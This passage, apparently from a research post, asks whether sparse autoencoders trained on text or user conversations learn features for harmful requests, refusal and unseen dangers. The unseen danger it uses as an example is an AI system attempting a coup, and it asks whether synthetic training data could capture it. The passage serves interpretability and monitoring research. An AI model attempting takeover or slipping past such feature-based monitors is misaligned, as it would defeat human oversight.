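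The fourth condition looks weakest. Kissane and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing it, but the test isn't clean because the Pile also contains some harmful requests, and the team was looking for a feature tied to refusal rather than to harm in general.

A text-trained dictionary could miss many concepts even if each condition usually holds. If five conditions each held independently for 80% of concepts, all five would hold for only about a third. The conditions are probably related, so the true share could be higher, but no one has measured it.

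The same experiment suggests that an SAE may be able to learn features for dangers that already occur in ordinary records of how people use a model, without relying on discussion of them. The conversation SAE learned a feature for harmful requests without anyone labelling which requests were harmful. An SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE did.

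There are no records of real cases for a danger that has never occurred, such as an AI system attempting a coup. Developers could have a language model write examples and add them to the training text. Kissane and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic researchers that adding synthetic text related to biological weapons made an SAE learn more features on that subject. But synthetic examples of coups would draw on the same stories about betrayal and killer robots that are already in the SAE's training text, and features learned from them might respond better to those stories than to a real attempt.
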